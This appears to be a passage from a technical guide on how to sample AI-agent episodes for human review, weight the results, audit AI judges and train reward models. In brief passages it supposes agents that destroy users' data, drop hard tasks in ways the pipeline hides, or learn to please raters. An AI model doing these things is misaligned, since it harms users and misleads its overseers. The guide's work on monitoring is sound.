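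Later work tries to set the mixture automatically. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows on the same Pew survey that targeting can do worse than random sampling if the model has learned from too little data. Its method estimates how large the model's errors are, allows for that estimate being wrong, and moves toward uniform sampling when the scores look unreliable. The paper also tests the method on three sets of texts that GPT-4o had labeled for political bias, politeness or misinformation. GPT-4o's stated confidence was often too high, so choosing texts by confidence alone often gave very imprecise results. The new method was essentially never worse than either targeted or random sampling. Its guarantee holds only for large samples, and a badly set allowance for error can still leave it too close to uniform sampling or too far from it. *Optimized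 Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning a smooth rule that turns noisy uncertainty scores into chances of review.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add predictions to LURE for use in programs that pick cases one at a time. On two image classification tasks with 500 labels, plain LURE did worse than random sampling, probably because the scores that guided its picks were poor. With predictions added, it beat random sampling in all but one setting, where the two were about equal. The predictions already explained part of the variation, so an unlucky weight caused less error.

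### Auditing an AI judge of agent episodes

Many evaluations of agents use a simpler correction. The team measures an AI judge's error rates once, on a set of hand-labeled episodes, and then applies them to every agent. If the judge passes a share $p$ of an agent's episodes, recognizes a share $s$ of real successes and rejects a share $t$ of real failures, the corrected success rate is

$$\frac{p+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

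This works only if the judge is equally accurate on every agent's episodes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents that suggests otherwise. Three AI judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of episodes, but 18% to 48% among the longest.

Suppose a judge rejects every failure and recognizes 85% of successes in short episodes and 35% in long ones. The team tests the judge on an equal number of short and long successes and finds that it recognizes 60% of them. Two agents both succeed 60% of the time, but one produces only short episodes and the other only long ones. The judge passes 51% of the first agent's episodes and 21% of the second's. After the correction, the team would report success rates of 85% and 35% for two equally good agents.

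In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this correction had an average error as large as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. When they combined the judge's verdicts with human labels on a random sample, following Zrnic and Candès's formula, the average error was below 0.3 points for every agent. In a second simulation, with 48 types of episode, labeling a random 12% of episodes gave a typical error of about 2 points. Correcting the judge separately for each type gave a typical error of 18.8 points with 600 labels and still 7.7 points with 4,800.

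Targeting the uncertain episodes hardly helped here either, reducing the typical error from 2.3 points to 2.1 in the simulation with four agents. A team that has an AI judge but doesn't much trust its confidence scores can therefore review episodes at random and lose little accuracy. These results come from partly synthetic data, and Ameur and colleagues say the method still needs testing on real agents with live judges.

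They also measured the effect of checking results too often. A 95% confidence interval is valid for one check of the data. If a team recalculates it after every episode and stops when the answer seems clear, each check is another chance to be wrong. Over 3,000 episodes, the usual intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Confidence sequences, which are wider intervals designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%. They are valid only if the agent doesn't change, so a team would have to start a new sequence after each update.

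### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these methods need inclusion probabilities that a program set and recorded. When people choose what to review or rate, the probabilities exist but are unknown. Recommender-system researchers have worked on this problem for years, because users choose which films and songs to rate. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (Saito, 2020) describes two causes of the imbalance in ratings. People tend to rate films they like and songs they either like or dislike, and they can mostly rate only what earlier recommendations showed them.

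The usual remedy is to estimate each rating's propensity, which is the probability that it exists, from facts such as the user's activity and the item's popularity. Each rating then counts as one divided by its estimated propensity. This is the Horvitz-Thompson method with guessed probabilities, and it is unbiased only if the guesses are right. Saito considers correct estimation "almost impossible" in practice. If $P$ is the true propensity and $\hat P$ the estimate, the possible bias grows with

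$$\left|1-\frac{P}{\hat P}\right|$$

If an episode's true propensity is 2%, an estimate of 4% gives a relative error of 0.5 in its weight, and an estimate of 0.5% gives a relative error of 3. Underestimating a propensity causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same factor, and it also produces the largest weights.

A "doubly robust" version adds predictions for the missing ratings, much as active inference does, but its accuracy still depends on the propensities and on those predictions. Saito avoids propensities by using two models to fill in ratings for items that users have not rated, then training a third on the most reliable of these ratings. On public datasets, this helped most where propensities were hard to estimate. The method is vulnerable to errors that the first two models share.

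Propensity methods also need an assumption that no amount of data on the reviewed cases can confirm. Morandi and Viswanathan state it for chatbot ratings: within each topic, whether a conversation gets a rating has nothing to do with whether it was good. In symbols, if $R$ is 1 for a rated conversation, $Y$ is its quality and $c$ its topic,

$$P(R\mid Y,c)=P(R\mid c)$$

The assumption may be reasonable if reviewers skip long transcripts because they are tedious, as long as the team knows each transcript's length and the skipping doesn't depend on quality in any other way. It fails for volunteered ratings because unhappy users rate more often than happy ones within every topic.

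Weighting by episode type also fails when reviewers look for failures. The reviewer in the running example, who was ten times as likely to pick a failing episode as a sound one, reported a failure rate of about 48%. That reviewer picked about 74 of the 900 routine episodes and 26 of the 100 unusual ones, so the estimated propensities are 8% and 26%. Weighting by them lowers the estimate only to about 40%, because it can't correct for the reviewer's preference for failing episodes within each type. Without a random sample for comparison, a team couldn't detect the remaining error of more than 30 points.

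## A review plan worked through with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A coding agent completes 100,000 episodes in a month, and an automatic trigger flags 2,000 of them as suspicious. The developer can pay for 1,000 human reviews, or about 83 hours of work at five minutes each. A program randomly draws 500 of the 98,000 unflagged episodes and 400 of the 2,000 flagged ones. Reviewers choose the remaining 100 themselves. In the random draws, they find 10 failures among the unflagged episodes and 120 among the flagged ones.

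| Group | Episodes | Random reviews | Failures found | Episodes each review represents | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 500 | 10 (2%) | 196 | 1,960 |
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 120 (30%) | 5 | 600 |
| Both | 100,000 | 900 | 130 | | 2,560 |

### What the reviews show

Pooling the 900 random reviews gives a failure rate of 14.4%, which is far too high. Flagged episodes make up 44% of those reviews but only 2% of the agent's work. Weighting each review by the number of episodes it represents gives 2,560 failures, or 2.56%. The margin of error is

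$$1.96\sqrt{0.98^2\times\frac{0.02\times 0.98}{500}+0.02^2\times\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{400}}\approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 percentage points either way. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so reviewing more flagged episodes would barely help. With only ten unflagged failures, the uncertainty is also lopsided. An exact calculation for 10 failures in 500 allows an unflagged rate between about 1.0% and 3.6%, which puts the overall rate between roughly 1.5% and 4.2%.

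The trigger flagged about 600 of the estimated 2,560 failures, or only 23%. Without weights, this rate would appear to be 92%, because 120 of the 130 failures that reviewers found were flagged.

Lawyers have the same problem when software sorts millions of documents for a court case. They run an elusion test, which checks a random sample of the documents that the software set aside as irrelevant. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes the test as supplementing or even replacing older checks. But *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, also from ACEDS, warns that using this sample alone can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. If the developer in the example sampled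 only unflagged episodes and assumed all 2,000 flags were correct, the trigger would appear to catch 51% of failures.

The 23% is a rough estimate. Given the range for the unflagged rate, it could be anywhere from about 14% to 39%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) found that the usual normal approximation often gives poor intervals for this kind of figure, so a team should use a method suited to small counts.

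A different split of the 900 random reviews would change both the precision and the number of failures found:

| Unflagged reviews | Flagged reviews | Margin of error (points) | Failures found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 882 (in proportion to size) | 18 | 1.0 | 23 |
| 844 (Neyman's rule) | 56 | 1.0 | 34 |
| 500 (the plan) | 400 | 1.2 | 130 |
| 100 | 800 | 2.7 | 242 |
| 0 | 900 | cannot be estimated | 270 |

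The plan is 0.2 points less precise than a proportional split but finds nearly six times as many failures, which makes it a good choice for a team that needs examples to train on.

### The 100 episodes that reviewers choose

The team leaves the chosen episodes out of both the failure rate and the estimate of what the trigger misses, because nobody knows how likely each was to be picked. If 40 of them were failures and the team pooled all 1,000 reviews, the apparent failure rate would rise to 17% and would depend on how well the reviewers search.

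Chosen episodes should stay in the pool for the random draws. Otherwise, the random sample would no longer represent all of the agent's work. When an episode is both chosen and drawn at random, a second reviewer who doesn't know about the first judgment can judge it for the random sample.

The 100 reviews are for finding kinds of failure that the trigger doesn't cover. Each new kind can become a rule for the trigger, a set of training examples, or a test that the team runs on every later version of the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting a test suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which 100 well-chosen reviews could plausibly supply.

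### When the reviewers are wrong

Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard for auditors of company accounts, notes that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a misstatement.

When failures are rare, false alarms matter more than misses. If reviewers wrongly fail 1% of sound episodes, about five of the ten failures they report among unflagged episodes are actually sound, and the estimate should be about 1,600 failures, not 2,560. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme case in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeler wrongly marks 0.1% of the others, about half of the violations it reports are false.

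A second reviewer should judge all ten unflagged failures, since each adds 196 to the estimate. Rechecking failures alone can only lower the estimate, so the second reviewer should also judge a random 50 of the 490 episodes that passed. One overlooked failure among those 50 would add about 1,900 to the estimate and would justify rechecking many more.

Some failures are caused by flawed tasks rather than by the agent. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which agents handle airline customers and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The review form therefore needs a separate answer for "the task was broken".

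### How the plan compares with published guidance

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, also advise including some random transcripts in every batch, which may reveal problems that the current signals miss. They suggest exploring broadly at first and relying more on signals later.

The plan samples rare but important categories at a higher rate. It also includes episodes that an automatic scanner did not flag, to measure what the scanner misses. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends both practices. It is a joint guide from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the evaluation group METR and others.

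The plan differs mainly in attaching an inclusion probability to every random review. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking an AI judge on a balanced subset of its verdicts and reporting figures such as the share of real cases it finds. Reviewers can find the judge's errors efficiently in a balanced subset, but they need to weight the results to estimate that share, as the gap between 92% and 23% illustrates. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week, and notes that this typically gives impressions instead of clear numbers. If a review program draws the transcripts with known probabilities, the same reading can provide both impressions and clear numbers.

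Dobi and colleagues describe the closest match, a system at Pinterest that has run daily for over a year. It measures what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps every item eligible. An AI model labels the sample, people check part of it, and weights correct the estimate for the unequal chances of selection. The risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, compared with sampling by views alone.

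Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement. A team with only 1,000 reviews can hardly reserve such labels for measurement alone, so the plan also uses most of them for training.

### Which labels go into training

Before anyone reads the episodes, the program randomly sets aside 200 of the 500 unflagged ones and 100 of the 400 flagged ones. The reward model trains on the remaining 600, plus the 100 that reviewers chose.

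The team can still use all 900 random reviews to estimate the agent's failure rate, because the agent produced those episodes before it learned from the labels. The team needs the held-out 300 to test the reward model and any new version of the trigger, because both would look too accurate if tested on episodes they had learned from.

The training set contains about 96 failures from the random draws, 90 flagged and six unflagged. If reviewers find another 40, failures make up 19% of the training set, compared with 2.56% of the agent's work. Full weighting would correct this, but each unflagged label would then count 49 times as much as a flagged one. The six unflagged failures would together have more than three times the influence of the 90 flagged ones, and the reward model might memorize them.

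A compromise is to take the square root, so that an unflagged label counts seven times as much. The team can include this version when it compares weighted and unweighted reward models on the held-out episodes. In that comparison, each unflagged episode represents 490 episodes and each flagged one represents 20. The chosen episodes have no known probability of selection, so the team must use its judgment to weight them. Giving them the same weight as flagged episodes is a reasonable start.

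One month's held-out set contains only about four unflagged failures, too few to distinguish between reward models that differ slightly. Keeping the sets from several months helps, as long as the team also reports results for the newest episodes separately.

The 100 chosen episodes also need a quota of successes, as red-teaming data does. Anthropic found that one-sided tests lead to one-sided improvement. If a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching for almost everything. Similarly, a reward model trained only on wrong deletions may learn to penalize every deletion.

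### If failures are rare and severe

Suppose the agent destroys a user's data in 20 of the 100,000 episodes, and the trigger flags ten of those. Under the plan, reviewers would find an average of two of the ten flagged episodes and have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the ten unflagged ones. In that case, most of the budget should go to a wide search.

Kirgis and colleagues use deleted databases as an example. People can easily confirm whether a reported deletion was real, so the search should aim mainly to miss as few deletions as possible. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes starting with "overzealous" AI reviewers that flagged, for example, every internet search, and removing false alarms later.

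The developer could flag every episode in which the agent runs a delete command. If there are 10,000 of these and a person needs 15 seconds to look at the command and its surroundings, checking them all takes about 42 hours, half of the budget. The other half covers 500 full reviews: 200 of the most doubtful deletions, 200 drawn at random from the other 90,000 episodes, and 100 that reviewers choose. If the 200 random reviews turn up no failures, they rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%, so they guard against an unexpected common problem but not against another rare disaster.

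Using scores to choose items within groups can give a more accurate estimate from the same number of random reviews. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) draws from each group in proportion to its size but favors items within it that look most likely to be errors. On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier got 1% of images wrong, 100 labels chosen this way gave about a ninth of the squared error of 100 random ones. On another set of digits, using the scores without groups worked better.

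Relying too heavily on a risk score makes estimates less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting items in proportion to their risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score instead made the interval 2.9 times as wide as this narrower one, because a few items received very large weights.

### If the agent changes every week

Even the monthly plan can detect only large changes. The failure rate has to move by about 2.4 percentage points between two months for the plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. From 2.56%, it would have to roughly double or fall almost to zero, so a fix that halved the agent's failures would probably go unnoticed.

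Dividing the reviews among four weekly versions makes the failure-rate estimates less precise. Each week would get 125 unflagged reviews, 100 flagged and 25 chosen, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. In about one week in 12, the unflagged sample would contain no failures. Moving 75 reviews a week from the flagged group to the random unflagged sample would leave 200 unflagged, 25 flagged and 25 chosen, and would reduce the margin to 1.9 points. It would also reduce the flagged failures available for training from about 30 a week to seven or eight.

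With this split, a four-week average has a margin of about 1.0 point, though it mixes four versions of the agent. The team can use that average to follow the trend and the weekly figure to catch sudden, large problems.

The trigger itself can give an earlier warning, because it scores every episode. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures, uses the identity

$$\text{failure rate}=\frac{\text{share flagged}\times\text{share of flags that are correct}}{\text{share of failures that get a flag}}$$

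For the monthly plan this is $0.02\times 0.30/0.234\approx 2.56\%$. If the share flagged rose to 3% the next week, the formula would give 3.8% with no new reviews. That estimate holds only if the other two shares stay the same, and a new version of the agent may well change them. A jump in flags is therefore a reason to order more random reviews rather than a measurement in itself.

### What to record

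The record should cover everything the agent did that month, including runs that never entered the pool of 100,000.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Third weekly release | Separates a change in the agent from a change in its tasks |
| Reason for exclusion | Crashed; customer opted out; none | Shows what the random sample leaves out |
| Trigger version and score | Version 4, 0.12 | Lets the team test a new trigger on old episodes |
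| Selection rule | Random, unflagged | Keeps chosen episodes out of the estimates |
| Inclusion probability | 0.51% | Sets the weight (1 divided by 0.0051, or 196) |
| Use | Training or held out | Prevents tests on training data |
| Judgment | Failure; reviewer 7; second version of the instructions | Reveals changes in reviewers or standards |

If two rules select the same episode, the record should list both rules. Dobi and colleagues save similar details for every daily run, so they can investigate an odd result by searching the records instead of starting a new study.

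Excluding runs can shift the estimated failure rate by more than the margin of error. If another 3,000 runs crashed and never entered the pool, the failure rate for all 103,000 runs could be from 2.5%, if none of the crashed runs counts as a failure, to 5.4%, if all do. Dubois and colleagues filter out empty and incomplete runs at the start of their worked example. That may suit a study of how agents refuse tasks, but a team that wants to know how often its agent fails should first count those runs and review a few dozen.

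### Warning signs

Suppose that, after a month of training, failures fall from 120 to 40 in the 400 flagged reviews but stay at 10 in the 500 unflagged ones. The weighted failure rate falls only from 2.56% to 2.16%, because training has mostly fixed the problems that the trigger detects. The pooled rate falls from 14.4% to 5.6%, which overstates the improvement. The trigger now catches 9% of failures, down from 23%.

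| Warning sign | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded runs rise | The agent ends hard tasks in ways that the pipeline drops, as Cursor's did, or a tool is broken | Run the same tasks with the previous policy and current tools; review 50 random discards |
| Failures fall in flagged episodes but not in random ones | Training fixed only what the trigger detects, or the agent now fails in ways it misses | Recalculate the share of failures caught; compare the kinds of unflagged failure before and after |
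| The reward model's accuracy falls on recent episodes | The policy has moved away from the labeled behavior, or reviewers have changed their standards | Have the same people judge a mixture of old and new episodes without dates |
| Users' ratings rise but random review finds no improvement | The agent has learned to please the people who rate, different people are rating, or the sample is too small | Compare who rates before and after; review random rated and unrated episodes |
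| The share flagged jumps after a trigger update | The new trigger has a different standard | Score the same episodes with both versions |

Any of these patterns can appear by chance in a single month, especially with only ten unflagged failures. The tests take little enough effort that anyone can run them before retraining the agent.

Good results deserve the same suspicion. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, saw a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data analysis test. He read the transcripts before reporting the improvement, and it began to look doubtful.

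### An experiment to compare selection rules

None of these records can show whether the selection rule caused a change in the agent, because the tasks, users and training also change from month to month. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims from logs without an experiment or something close to one.

A direct experiment starts with identical copies of one agent and its reward model. Each copy trains on 1,000 labeled episodes chosen by a different rule: random, triggered, reviewer-chosen, or the mixture in the plan. Everything else stays the same, including the number of training steps. The same people judge all the episodes, in mixed order and without knowing which rule chose them. People who search for failures pass the episodes they find to others to judge, so that their expectations don't affect the labels. Because searching takes extra time, the team should also compare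 the rules at equal hours of work.

The choice of which episodes to label affects which episodes the agent produces next, so the experiment should run for at least three rounds, with each copy of the agent trained on new labels from its own latest episodes. Each rule also needs about five training runs, since two runs with the same rule can turn out quite differently.

Finally, every trained agent attempts the same random sample of tasks from real use, and reviewers judge the results without knowing which agent produced them. Using the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Let $b$ be the share of tasks that only the first agent fails and $c$ the share that only the second fails. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of tasks needed is about

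$$n\approx 7.84\times\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

Suppose one agent fails on 2.5% of tasks and the other on 1.5%, and both fail on the same 1%. Then $b=1.5\%$ and $c=0.5\%$, and the team needs about 1,560 tasks. If the two agents attempted different tasks, the team would need about 3,100 per agent.

Four rules with five runs each would produce about 31,000 attempts to judge, which would take 2,600 hours at five minutes each. Few teams could spare that much time. Using tasks that a program can check, such as code with thorough tests, would reduce the hours needed, because people would review only a random sample of the results.

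The team can start with less labeling by having people label one random pool of 5,000 episodes and using each rule to select 1,000 of them. It then trains a reward model on each selection and tests the models on a separate random sample. Each episode has the same label whichever rule selects it, so differences in judgment can't explain the result. Labeling the pool takes about 420 hours, and labeling the test sample adds to that. This comparison can show which rule gives the better reward model after one round, but not how the agent's behavior would change over several.
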